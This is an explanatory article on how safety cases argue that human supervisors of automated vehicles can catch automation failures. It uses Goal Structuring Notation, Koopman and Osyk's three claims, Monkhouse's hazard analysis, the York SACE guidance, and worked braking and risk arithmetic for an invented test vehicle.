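# Safety-case arguments for the human supervisors of autonomous vehicles

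## Safety cases, goal structuring and the human supervisor

Many automated vehicles depend on a person to step in when the automation goes wrong. A company testing a robotaxi puts an employee behind the wheel. A car that steers itself on the motorway relies on its owner to watch the road, and a driverless van may need help from a control room when it gets stuck. Here, "supervisor" means any of these people, and "automation" means the hardware and software that drives the vehicle while engaged. An automation failure is any behaviour of the automation that would lead to harm if nobody corrected it. The cause can be a broken sensor, or software that is working as designed in a situation its engineers did not foresee.

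Before such a vehicle goes on a public road, somebody has to judge whether the vehicle and its supervisor are safe enough together. Engineers in several industries justify such judgements with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains the terms of a very similar definition. "Acceptably" is needed because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the case must rely on some notion of tolerable risk. The environment matters because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place (Kelly's example is a house brick). A "system" can be a set of operating procedures as well as a machine, so it can include a supervisor's instructions and shift rules.

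### Why regulators ask for an argument

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people, did much to spread them. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, which Thompson and Taylor (2018) quote in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that the law should oblige operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Regulations requiring this came into force on 31 May 1993, according to the British safety regulator HSE.

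Piper Alpha and the railway where the Clapham disaster happened already had safety standards, but according to Kelly, the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Under a purely prescriptive regime, an operator claims to be safe because it meets the regulator's requirements. A safety case regime also makes the operator responsible for the argument that the system is safe.

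A dispute over relief valves illustrates the difference. After the Texas City refinery disaster, the US workplace safety agency proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to carry out certain risk reductions. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, reports that BP defended its handling of the valves by saying the industry's performance standard was only a recommended practice, so no rule obliged the company to apply it to existing equipment. Most safety case regimes come with a general legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Hopkins argues that BP's defence would not have helped under such a duty, because the question would have been whether the company had done what it reasonably could.

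Under this approach, a regulator can still impose some rules and can enforce the standards that an operator names in its own case. But the regulator needs the expertise to reject a bad argument. Hopkins gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident review called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had missed the hazards that led to the crash, and had passed an internal approval meeting without outside challenge.

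Vehicle regulators have recently moved toward safety cases too. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which centres on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as the session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows.

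### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case can contain extensive evidence and still lack an argument. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that many presented hundreds of pages of analysis without explaining how it related to safety. Kelly remarks that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. Prose makes the argument even harder to follow when engineers write it badly or fill it with cross-references.

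Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument so that each step is visible. Researchers at the University of York created it in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' organisation, publishes the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The small invented example below is about a test vehicle, T, with a supervisor at the wheel, and uses indentation in place of the usual boxes and arrows.

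- G1 (goal): Automation failures in test vehicle T pose an acceptably low risk on route R.
  - C1 (context): Route R, driven in daylight at 50 km/h or less.
  - C2 (context): The company's written limit on test risk.
  - A1 (assumption): A supervisor sits in the driver's seat throughout every run.
  - S1 (strategy): Argument over the override controls and the person who uses them.
    - J1 (justification): The automation is unproven, so the argument takes no credit for its reliability.
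    - G2 (goal): Braking or steering by the supervisor overrides the automation.
      - Sn1 (solution): Results of override tests on a closed track.
      - Sn2 (solution): Fault tree for the override circuit.
    - G3 (undeveloped goal): The supervisor brakes or steers in time to prevent harm when the automation fails.

A goal is a claim, so it must be worded as a full statement that could be false. "Supervisor training" would not work as a goal. A solution is a reference to an item of evidence, not a claim, so SCSC asks for a noun phrase. (The fault tree in Sn2 shows which combinations of component faults could disable the override.) The strategy explains how the author infers the higher goal from the lower ones. It adds no claim, so G1 would still rest on G2 and G3 together if S1 were deleted. Whoever draws this structure is asserting that G1 is true if G2 and G3 are both true.

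Context sets the scope, so this argument does not cover a run at night, whatever the test results show. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where they attach, so A1 holds for G2 and G3 without being repeated. A justification gives the author's reason for a choice and applies only to the element beside it.

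GSN marks G3 with a hollow diamond to show that it is undeveloped, meaning the claim has no support yet. In this example, a track test and a fault tree quickly complete the engineering half of the argument, but the human half remains unsupported. J1 makes that support harder to provide, because an argument that takes no credit for the automation's reliability relies on the supervisor to catch every failure.

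Engineers who build many similar systems can reuse the shape of an argument. Replacing "test vehicle T" and "route R" with blanks turns the example into a rough pattern that the next team can fill in. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, define a safety case pattern as a reusable argument structure, together with the types of evidence it needs, from which an engineer can create a specific case. SCSC adds that a pattern should come with a written explanation of its purpose, where it applies, and what work remains after someone has used it. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, wrote two patterns for vehicles that take instructions in ordinary language, one for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it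 accepts suitable ones.

Setting out an argument in GSN does not make it true. SCSC states explicitly that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that readers have to decide for themselves whether the support is adequate. GSN does let them object to a specific part of the argument. A reader of the example could accept G2, ask whether the track tests covered a wet surface, and then see that G3 has no support.

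### Who the supervisors are

The usual terms for these roles come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system does all the driving, wherever a human could). The levels help distinguish five kinds of supervisor.

| Supervisor | What the automation does | What the supervisor does | SAE level |
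|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver at the wheel | Usually all the driving, with a system still in development | Watches throughout and corrects errors unprompted | That of the system under test, often 4 |
| Driver of a partly automated car | Steering and speed together | Watches the road, responds to events and corrects errors unprompted | 2 |
| User who must answer a takeover request | All the driving, under set conditions | Stays ready, and drives when the system asks or the vehicle evidently fails | 3 |
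| Remote driver | Varies | Operates the vehicle from somewhere other than the driver's seat | Commonly 2 or 3 |
| Remote assistant | All the driving, including coming to a safe stop | Sends information or instructions | 4 or 5 |

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the automation is designed to work. In a takeover, control passes from the automation to the supervisor. Level 3 designs rely on a person to take over when the system reaches the edge of its domain or breaks down. At Level 4, the automation has to manage without a person, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state.

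Remote driving and remote assistance are easy to confuse. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) illustrates the difference with a passing manoeuvre. If a remote operator drives the vehicle through the manoeuvre, that is remote driving and the vehicle is Level 3. If the operator sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the vehicle is Level 4.

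SAE reserves the verb "supervise" for drivers at Levels 1 and 2, who have to watch the automation and correct its mistakes. Here, "supervisor" also covers people whom SAE would call fallback-ready users or remote assistants. They all raise the same problem for a safety case, though to different degrees. A test driver or the driver of a Level 2 car has to notice the failure unaided. The Level 3 user usually gets a request to take over, and has to resume a task that the automation has been doing alone.

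SAE International defines the roles at each level of driving automation by what the designers expect of each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Citing "Level 2" in a safety case therefore shows only that the design expects the driver to pay attention, not that the driver is doing so.

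### The person as a safety function

In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009) argue that a person who stands by to intervene when problems arise is providing a safety function, which is meant to stop a dangerous condition from becoming an accident. The safety case must therefore include an argument that the person will provide this function reliably, just as an engineer who relies on a relief valve must show that it will open when the pressure rises. They accept that using a person in this way can work and has a long history, but write that the argument for it is "often ignored or downplayed".

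Suppose the engineers working on vehicle T list its hazards: the automation overlooks a pedestrian, misreads a lane marking, or brakes for a shadow. They could easily write "The supervisor will deal with it" beside every one. Alexander and colleagues single out this reply, "It's ok, the operator will prevent that", as a false panacea. GSN also offers a tidy way to make this error. If the example had included "the supervisor is attentive" as an assumption beside A1, the hardest claim in the case would have been easy to overlook and unsupported by evidence, and everything below would have depended on it.

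Their main reason for doubt comes from the control rooms of nuclear and chemical plants. Operators there struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods and then have to act suddenly, without the understanding or practice the emergency requires. Constant involvement protects pilots and air traffic controllers from this problem. Alexander and colleagues were thinking mostly of uncrewed aircraft, and they offer an analogy, with no measurements of anyone supervising a car. The analogy does fit the test driver well, because shifts get quieter as the automation improves.

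As one precaution, they recommend first analysing the system without its pure safety features, which include any operator who is there only for safety. For vehicle T, that means working out what the automation would hit with nobody in the seat. The result is a list of what the supervisor has to prevent. Without this step, a safety case cannot establish how demanding the supervisor's job is.

The analysis then has to include the supervisor again, and engineers disagree about whether an operator belongs inside the system or in its environment. Alexander and colleagues propose a practical answer, the "Combined Autonomous System", which consists of the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator. Engineers analyse this unit scenario by scenario. If the scenario is a child running out from behind a parked van on route R, they can examine how the whole unit responds, including the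 sensors, the planning software, the cabin display, the supervisor's gaze and the foot above the brake. From outside, the unit looks like an ordinary vehicle with a driver, so the top-level safety requirements can be the same. Engineers then decide how to divide the work between machine and person as part of the design.

The authors consider this proposal only adequate. They warn that when a single operator is responsible, that operator easily takes all the blame. If G3 turns out false on the road, the obvious conclusion is that the supervisor failed, and the company's choices of shift length and display layout go unnoticed. They would prefer a model of the whole system in which both people and machines have responsibilities, capabilities and limits, but they concede that engineers lack the methods and textbooks for it.

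Newer guidance from York still leaves much of the argument about the human supervisor to whoever writes the safety case. The top-level pattern in Hawkins and colleagues splits the claim that an autonomous system is safe into two claims, that it is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. Their description of that top level includes a human operator only under the second claim, as someone who may take control once the system is outside its context. A test vehicle or a Level 2 car also needs its supervisor inside the context, on ordinary roads in ordinary weather, so its safety case needs an argument about the supervisor there. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) outlines such an argument for test drivers and suggests that a similar approach could work for production cars with highly capable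 partial automation.

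## How the supervisor argument is broken into goals

The sketch of a safety case for test vehicle T left one goal undeveloped: that the supervisor brakes or steers in time to prevent harm when the automation fails. Koopman and Osyk divide a goal of this kind into three claims. They hold that a credible safety case for road testing should show that

- the supervisor is alert and able to respond to an automation failure in time;
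- the supervisor manages automation failures adequately;
- the failure profile is compatible with effective human supervision.

The failure profile means the kinds of automation failure that occur, how often they occur, and how much warning each one gives.

Alertness and adequate management are claims about the supervisor. In a post that presents part of the paper, Koopman (2019) explains that a safety case needs both because a supervisor may react too late or react wrongly, and either can lead to a crash. Koopman's first version of the argument did not include the failure profile, which is a claim about the machine. In April 2018, shortly after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, Koopman (2018) suggested a simpler strategy. The company would ensure that the supervisor always pays attention and has time to react, and that the vehicle obeys when the supervisor does react.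 Koopman added that "whether the autonomy fails doesn't enter into it", except that the automation must get out of the way.

That version appeals to companies because they can explain why their testing is safe without revealing how the automation works or proving that it works well. Under justification J1 in the sketch for vehicle T, the argument likewise did not rely on the automation's reliability. But some automation failures leave the supervisor no time to react, and supervisors tend to lose focus when failures are rare. By 2019 Koopman was writing that the failure profile must be "appropriate" rather than low. A company that accepts this must know a good deal about how its automation fails before it can make claims about its supervisors.

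### A pedestrian at 50 km/h

Suppose vehicle T is driving along route R at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a dry day. A pedestrian steps off the far kerb 60 metres ahead and walks across without looking. The automation fails to recognise the pedestrian and keeps the vehicle at the same speed, and nothing in the cabin gives a warning.

A car that brakes with constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. When the automation works, T brakes comfortably at 3 m/s², so it has to start about 32 metres before the pedestrian. A supervisor who brakes hard can reach about 7 m/s² and needs only 14 metres. An attentive supervisor therefore gets the first sign of trouble when T passes the 32-metre point without slowing, and must have the brakes fully on by the 14-metre point. T covers the distance between them in 1.3 seconds. (The supervisor could brake earlier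 on a hunch, but someone who brakes for every pedestrian before the automation has had a chance to react is not testing much.)

The Tempe crash resembled this example in one important way. According to the investigators' preliminary report, quoted in Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, Uber did not enable emergency braking while the computer was driving, to make erratic behaviour less likely. Uber relied on the operator to intervene and had not designed the system to alert them.

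Suppose the company that runs T sets a limit of 1.2 seconds from the first visible sign of failure to full braking. Somebody can still get hurt if any one of Koopman and Osyk's three claims is false, even when the other two are true.

Alertness fails if the supervisor is looking down at a tablet when T passes the 32-metre point. The supervisor looks up, understands at once and brakes as hard as possible, but 1.7 seconds have passed and only 8 metres remain. T hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The failure had left enough time for an alert supervisor to act, and hard braking was the correct response.

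In another run, the supervisor is watching the road. The supervisor notices that T is not braking and acts within 0.8 seconds, but swerves into the next lane without checking it and hits a cyclist. The supervisor was alert and reacted in time to a failure that a person could have handled, but handled it badly.

A different failure shows how the failure profile alone can go wrong. This time T recognises the pedestrian and starts to brake comfortably at 32 metres, as the supervisor expects. Six metres before the pedestrian, when T has slowed to 22 km/h, the software loses track of the pedestrian and releases the brakes. The supervisor would have to brake fully within about 0.6 seconds to stop in time. A supervisor who makes the right decision and brakes fully after one second is within the company's limit, but T has already reached the pedestrian by then.

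An investigator who considered only the two claims about the person would probably record a slow reaction in this last crash. The company might then retrain the supervisor, which would achieve very little. It needs to fix the software, lower the speed or take the car off the road.

### The goal tree

In the tree below, G4, G5 and G6 are Koopman and Osyk's three claims, almost word for word. Koopman's essays are the source of the risk benchmark in C2, the monitoring of gaze and fatigue, the pedestrian display, the continued training of supervisors, and the idea that T should handle ordinary pedestrians by itself. The rest, including every number, is a worked reconstruction and does not reproduce the paper's diagram.

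- G1 (goal): Automation failures in test vehicle T pose an acceptably low risk on route R.
  - C1 (context): Route R, driven in daylight at 50 km/h or less.
  - C2 (context): "Acceptably low" meaning no higher than the risk from an ordinary driver in an ordinary car.
  - A1 (assumption): A supervisor sits in the driver's seat throughout every run.
  - S1 (strategy): Argument over the override controls and the person who uses them.
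    - G2 (goal): Braking or steering by the supervisor overrides the automation.
      - Sn1: Results of override tests on a closed track.
      - Sn2: Fault tree for the override circuit.
    - G3 (goal): The supervisor brakes or steers in time to prevent harm when the automation fails.
      - C3 (context): List of the failures that would cause harm with nobody in the seat.
      - A2 (assumption): The road and tyres allow braking at 7 m/s².
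      - S2 (strategy): Argument over the supervisor's alertness, the supervisor's handling of failures, and the failures themselves.
        - J2 (justification): No supervisor can catch every conceivable failure, so the argument has to cover the failures too.
        - G4 (goal): The supervisor is alert and responds to an automation failure in time.
          - C4 (context): "In time" meaning full braking, or an equivalent steering response, within 1.2 seconds of the first visible sign of failure.
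          - G4.1 (goal): The supervisor watches the road throughout every run.
            - Sn3: Gaze and fatigue recordings from test runs.
          - G4.2 (goal, detection): The supervisor notices that the automation is failing or about to fail.
            - Sn4: Detection rates in staged failures, with a display that outlines the pedestrians T has recognised.
          - G4.3 (goal): The supervisor responds within the limit in C4.
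            - Sn5: Response times from the same staged failures.
        - G5 (goal): The supervisor manages automation failures adequately.
          - G5.1 (goal, situational awareness): The supervisor knows what is around T, understands what T is doing, and foresees what comes next.
            - Sn6: Supervisors' answers to questions about the scene during paused simulator runs.
          - G5.2 (goal, mitigation): The supervisor's action prevents or reduces the harm and causes no comparable harm elsewhere.
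            - Sn7: Scores from emergency manoeuvres on a closed track.
          - G5.3 (goal): The supervisor keeps these skills through long periods without a failure.
            - Sn8: Results of repeat tests at fixed intervals.
        - G6 (goal): The failure profile is compatible with effective human supervision.
          - C5 (context): The software version now on the road.
          - G6.1 (goal): Every failure in C3 leaves at least 1.2 seconds between its first visible sign and the last moment to act.
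            - Sn9: Timing analysis of failures in simulation and on a closed track.
          - G6.2 (goal): Failures occur at a rate at which supervisors stay attentive.
            - Sn10: Failure log, matched with the recordings in Sn3.
          - G6.3 (goal): T rarely endangers pedestrians or cyclists even without an intervention.
            - Sn11: Results of closed-track tests with dummy pedestrians and cyclists.

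The list in C3 comes from the supervisor-free analysis that Alexander and colleagues recommend. The support for G6.1 depends on how complete that list is. If nobody thought of brakes that release six metres before a pedestrian, G6.1 will look true even though the timing analysis does not cover that failure.

J2 has replaced J1. The argument for vehicle T now relies on the automation failing in ways that people can deal with, though it still does not rely on the automation being good. The company therefore also needs evidence that the automation fails in those ways.

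Detection sits under G4 because a supervisor cannot respond in time to a failure that they have not noticed. Situational awareness sits under G5 because it guides the choice of action, but poor understanding can also delay a response. For example, a supervisor who sees the pedestrian but believes that T is about to brake will wait. An author could therefore reasonably put situational awareness under G4, or under both goals, as long as it appears somewhere with its own evidence.

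G2 claims that the vehicle responds to the supervisor's commands, a part of Koopman's 2018 strategy that the later three claims do not spell out. Koopman also wanted engineers to design the takeover mechanism to a suitable functional safety standard, which governs how safety equipment behaves when its own parts fail. Track tests alone would not satisfy such a standard, because a switch can work in every test and still fail later.

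A false assumption can invalidate the goals that depend on it. Context C1 limits the tests to daylight but does not exclude rain. If a wet road reduces hard braking from 7 to 5 m/s², the supervisor needs 19 metres to stop instead of 14, and the time available shrinks from 1.3 seconds to 0.9. A2 is then false, and so is G6.1, for a failure that it covered on a dry day. The supervisor could meet the 1.2-second limit every time and still hit the pedestrian. The company would have to stop testing in the rain, lower the speed, or show that its supervisors can react faster.

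In comments from 2018, Koopman praised a 2015 British code of practice for testing because it requires procedures against fatigue, but criticized it for not explicitly requiring companies to collect data showing that the procedures keep drivers alert. Sn3 therefore consists of recordings of supervisors at work rather than a shift roster, which would show only what the company intended.

G6.3 also comes from those comments. Koopman argues that test cars should already respond properly to vulnerable road users, so that the supervisor handles surprises rather than serving as the main means of control. This condition is sensible, but it is in tension with G6.2. As dangerous failures become rarer, supervisors have less to keep them attentive, and evidence from earlier software may no longer support G4. Koopman therefore wants companies to revisit the argument periodically as the automation improves,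 and calls it "dangerously incorrect" to assume that they can relax supervision as it does.

### Starting from hazards

A safety case can also start from the ways a driver and a machine might go wrong together. Monkhouse's doctoral thesis at York, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), develops such an argument. It responds to a contradiction between advocates of automation, who present the driver's mistakes as the problem to solve, and car engineers, who treat the driver as the last line of defence. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, engineers presume that more than 90% of drivers will keep control after a fault unless the situation makes this difficult. Monkhouse points out that the driver in this model is already controlling the car and aware of the situation, whereas a driver who has handed over the steering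 may be neither.

Monkhouse's pattern has its own numbering. In simplified wording, the main goals are these.

- G1: The driver and the automation do not cause accidents through the way they share control.
  - G2: The analysis identifies every unsafe control action and loss scenario that results from shared control.
  - G3: The safety requirements mitigate all of these unsafe actions and scenarios.
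  - G4: Tests demonstrate that the feature shares control safely.

The evidence for G2 comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis based on control loops. An analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to each controller. The analyst then takes each control action and asks when it could be dangerous. Braking, for example, could be dangerous if it doesn't happen when it is needed, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or goes on too long. For each of these unsafe control actions, the analyst describes how it could happen, and this description is called a loss scenario.

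In a conventional STPA diagram, the driver usually sits at the top, as an operator giving orders to a machine. Monkhouse puts the driver and the automation inside the same control structure and lists the driving tasks the feature involves, such as keeping in lane or avoiding obstacles. For each task, the analyst records who does it, who monitors it, and who keeps the vehicle safe during it. Besides the usual questions about faulty sensors and software, Monkhouse asks whether the driver could misjudge an event, misunderstand what the automation is doing, respond too slowly, or choose the wrong action.

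Monkhouse applies these questions to a highway assist feature, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. In one scenario, the driver sees an object on the road far ahead and then feels the steering wheel move. The driver assumes the car has detected the object and is steering around it, but the car is only centring itself in the lane. On route R, a supervisor could make the same mistake by feeling T slow for a bend and assuming it is braking for the pedestrian. Gaze recordings would not reveal this mistake, because the supervisor would be watching the road.

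Other scenarios involve a request to take over. A driver who has never experienced one may be startled and react slowly, or strong sunlight may wash out a warning on the instrument panel. In another scenario, the driver accidentally nudges the steering wheel, and the feature registers this as an override and switches off.

Under G3, engineers turn the scenarios into requirements. For the accidental nudge, Monkhouse suggests specifying how large and how long a steering input must be before it cancels the feature. A second requirement would be that it is always obvious to the driver whether the feature is controlling the car's position in the lane. Tests of each requirement and further tests of the loss scenarios support G4.

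This pattern gives much more detail than Koopman and Osyk's three claims about how a supervisor might come to fail, and it leads directly to design changes. Its weakness is that no goal covers how reliably the driver performs. Engineers can satisfy a requirement for a clear display, and pass every test of it, even if the driver seldom looks at it. The tests under G4 could include distracted drivers, but the pattern sets no standard for how many must respond in time.

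The word "every" in G2 is also hard to defend. Monkhouse compared the results for highway assist with another team's analysis of lane centring and found different hazard causes, but could not tell whether the method or the analysts explained the difference. Engineers at Oxbotica, a self-driving software developer, gave differing answers when they filled in the table of responsibilities for their own system. That could reflect a weakness in the method or uneven knowledge of the system. Either way, it is worrying for a safety case, because the analysis is not finished until the team agrees on who is responsible for avoiding obstacles.

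Monkhouse presents the work as a proof of concept. The worked safety case is for an automated lane keeping system and has no test evidence to support G4. Oxbotica's principal validation engineer thought the overall pattern was representative of how companies validate highly automated driving, but found it somewhat artificial to separate shared-control requirements from the others, since teams normally test them together.

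### Handover as a fallback

SACE, the York guidance that Hawkins and colleagues reissued as version 1.1 in July 2026, introduces the human operator under G7, its claim about safety outside the operating context. Three goals support G7: the system must detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (G7.1), have a strategy that keeps it safe outside that domain (G7.2), and remain safe whenever it crosses the boundary (G7.3).

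Handing control to a person is one possible strategy under G7.2. Hawkins and colleagues call it a minimum risk strategy and give several alternatives. A submersible that sinks below its permitted depth can rise again, and a satellite can turn its solar panels to the sun and wait for commands. A car cannot change extreme weather, so its designers need another way to minimise the risk, and handing control to a human driver is a tempting option.

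Hawkins and colleagues warn of five problems with it.

- Handover time: a driver may take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car. Reacting is only the beginning, because the driver also has to work out what is going on.
- Monitoring: watching a machine is dull, people are generally bad at it, and they often miss the moment to intervene. The information they need may also arrive late, especially if they are somewhere else.
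- Competency: people who rarely take over get little practice, and the handovers that do occur tend to come in difficult conditions.
- Unsafe override: an operator who misunderstands what the automation is doing may take control from a system that was behaving safely, and make matters worse.
- Authority: the person and the automation may each act as though the other is in control, or as though neither has handed over.

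At 50 km/h a car travels nearly half a kilometre in 35 seconds. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* makes a similar comparison for production cars, where a drive can turn fatal within seconds but a driver who has mentally tuned out may need tens of seconds to regain situational awareness. These figures are compatible with the 1.2-second limit for vehicle T because its supervisor is supposed to be watching the road already. But if G4.1 is false, the supervisor would miss the limit by so much that no plausible improvement in brakes or training could make up for it.

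Hawkins and colleagues set out the five problems in a note, and notes in SACE only clarify or advise, while the word "shall" marks what a team must do. The team must look for unsafe transitions, so it could hardly ignore a late handover. But the argument pattern under G7 has no goal about the operator's vigilance or skill. In an accompanying table of transitions, Hawkins and colleagues write that a move to manual control should be safe if the handover succeeds and happens within an appropriate time. Most of what a safety case for a supervisor has to prove is that those two conditions are met.

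G7 does not cover the pedestrian on route R either. T has not crossed any boundary when it fails to brake, so nothing triggers a handover. The developers would have to mitigate the failure as a hazard inside the operating context.

### Gaps in each structure

Of the five problems, only unsafe override exposes a gap in the tree for vehicle T. Suppose T slows for a pedestrian whom the supervisor cannot see behind a parked van. The supervisor takes this for a false alarm and presses the accelerator, causing the collision that the automation was about to prevent. G3 can still be true despite the collision, because it concerns only what the supervisor does when the automation fails, and here the automation was working. G2 is also true, because the override did what the supervisor asked.

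G1 has the same gap, because it covers only the risk from automation failures. A complete safety case would extend G1 to cover all the risk of driving T on route R, and add a goal that the supervisor's interventions do not create unacceptable risk when the automation is working. Simulator runs in which the car brakes correctly for something hard to see could provide some of the evidence for the new goal.

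The table compares where each structure deals with this event and four others.

| Event on route R | Tree built on Koopman and Osyk | Monkhouse | Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor looks down and brakes too late | G4 | Loss scenario: slow response | Note on monitoring |
| Supervisor swerves into a cyclist | G5 | Loss scenario: wrong action | Note on competency, in part |
| Brakes release six metres from the pedestrian | G6 | Loss scenario, but no minimum warning time | Hazard inside the operating context |
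| Supervisor accelerates while T brakes correctly | No goal | Loss scenario: misunderstanding | Note on unsafe override |
| Supervisor and automation steer at the same time | G2, in part | Unsafe control action | Note on authority |

Koopman and Osyk's claims make the best main structure for the argument because they state what must be true of the supervisor and of the failures before anyone can rely on the combination. They give little help in finding the failures. Monkhouse's analysis could be used to find them, which would fill in the list in C3 and suggest mistakes to stage in the tests behind Sn4 to Sn7. The five problems in SACE are most useful to a reviewer, who can check that a finished argument has a goal addressing each one.

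## How automation failures and supervisor failures combine

Koopman and Osyk's claims about alertness, handling and the failure profile are separate goals in the safety case for vehicle T, but together they determine how often an automation failure gets past the supervisor. Koopman and Osyk model this as a product:

rate of unmitigated failures = automation failure rate × miss probability

The miss probability is the chance that the supervisor fails to prevent harm once an automation failure has begun. It includes cases where the supervisor never notices the failure, brakes too late, or swerves into a cyclist.

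Engineers use the same calculation for a pump with a backup pump, where they can often treat the backup's reliability as fixed. But supervisors tend to lose focus when failures are rare, so a supervisor's probability of missing a failure depends on how often the automation fails.

Suppose vehicle T's automation fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles and its supervisors miss 1 failure in 1,000, so there is one unmitigated failure per million miles. The company then installs a new release that fails once every 10,000 miles. At 50 km/h, a supervisor used to encounter a failure about every 32 hours of driving, and now encounters one about every 320 hours, or two months of full-time work. If supervisors on the new release miss 1 failure in 50, there is one unmitigated failure every 500,000 miles, which makes testing twice as dangerous even though the automation fails one-tenth as often.

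Risk falls from one release to the next only if the miss probability grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks. In the example, failures became 10 times rarer but the miss probability grew by a factor of 20, so the risk doubled. If supervisors had missed 1 in 200 failures instead, the miss probability would have grown by a factor of 5 and the risk would have halved.

The same condition holds for gradual change. Write λ for the automation failure rate and *q*(λ) for the miss probability at that rate, so that the rate of unmitigated failures is λ*q*(λ). This falls as λ falls only if

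−(λ/*q*) × d*q*/dλ < 1

In words, a 1% drop in the failure rate must raise the miss probability by less than 1%.

At worst, the supervisor misses every failure. If T's automation failed less than once in a million miles, the test would therefore be safer than it was at the start, even with the supervisor asleep. Between one failure per thousand miles and one per million, a lower failure rate alone does not guarantee a safer test.

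The product also leaves out harm that the supervisor causes by overriding T when it is right, such as by pressing the accelerator while T is braking for a hidden pedestrian. This harm adds a separate term to the total risk, and making automation failures rarer does not remove it.

### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman divides the range from very bad to nearly perfect automation into five regions of supervisability.

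| Region | Automation failures | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous ones every few seconds | Should end the test and demand more development |
| 2 | Moderately frequent, with another likely within seconds or minutes | Tends to stay attentive, but may handle a failure badly and eventually tires |
| 3 | Infrequent | May lose focus, then respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequent, and the automation detects most of them itself | Can cope while fairly disengaged, if the warning comes early enough |
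| 5 | Practically none | Is there in case the automation turns out to fail after all |

Koopman expects supervisors to become steadily less reliable from region 1 through region 5. Overall safety is lowest in region 3, where automation failures are still common enough to matter but too rare to keep supervisors alert. Koopman calls this region the "valley of degraded supervision", after the dip it makes in a graph of overall safety.

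The regions have no numerical boundaries, but by Koopman's description, vehicle T had already left region 2 when it failed once in 32 hours. Real test fleets have varied widely on this scale. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) compiles the reports that companies testing in California must file on disengagements, which are transfers of control from the automation to the driver after a failure. In the later of two annual reports, Mercedes-Benz recorded one disengagement for every 2 miles and Waymo one for about every 5,200. If disengagements are even a rough guide to failures, a Mercedes-Benz supervisor was in region 2 and a Waymo supervisor was probably in region 3.

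Koopman's published curves are hypothetical. In one, supervisors cope comparatively well and the test stays acceptably safe. In the other, they cope less well, and at some automation failure rates the test is more dangerous than an ordinary car with an ordinary driver. The curves illustrate an argument and can't establish the failure rate at which the valley of degraded supervision begins.

The argument also requires that boredom raise the probability of a missed failure faster than failures become rarer, because otherwise risk does not increase. Laboratory studies of vigilance can show that attention declines during a quiet watch, but that alone does not show how steeply it declines over months of road testing.

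There is some reason to think that the decline levels off. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied a computer aid that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. They warned that readers might become less attentive if the aid improved. But the aid missed cancers so rarely that readers might see too few misses to notice an improvement, and so might not change their behaviour. Likewise, a supervisor may behave much the same whether they meet a failure every two months or every two years. Once the supervisor's probability of missing a failure stops rising, each further improvement in the automation reduces the risk proportionally.

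### Scenes that are hard for both

So far the example has used a single failure rate and a single miss probability for all driving. In practice both vary from scene to scene, and multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer.

Suppose T meets two kinds of scene equally often. In the easy one, a pedestrian crosses an empty street in good light. In the hard one, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars against a low sun. The probabilities below are per encounter, and those in the supervisor's column are conditional on the automation having failed.

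| Scene | Automation fails | Supervisor misses the failure | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Hard | 0.0019 | 0.039 | 0.0000741 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0000371 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00002, or 2 unmitigated failures in 100,000 encounters. The true figure is 3.7 in 100,000, nearly twice as many.

The automation has 95% of its failures in hard scenes, where supervisors are also most likely to miss them. Supervisors miss 3.7% of the failures that actually occur, and the product model gives the right answer with that figure. It gives the wrong answer if the company instead uses the 2% miss rate it finds by staging equal numbers of failures in easy and hard scenes.

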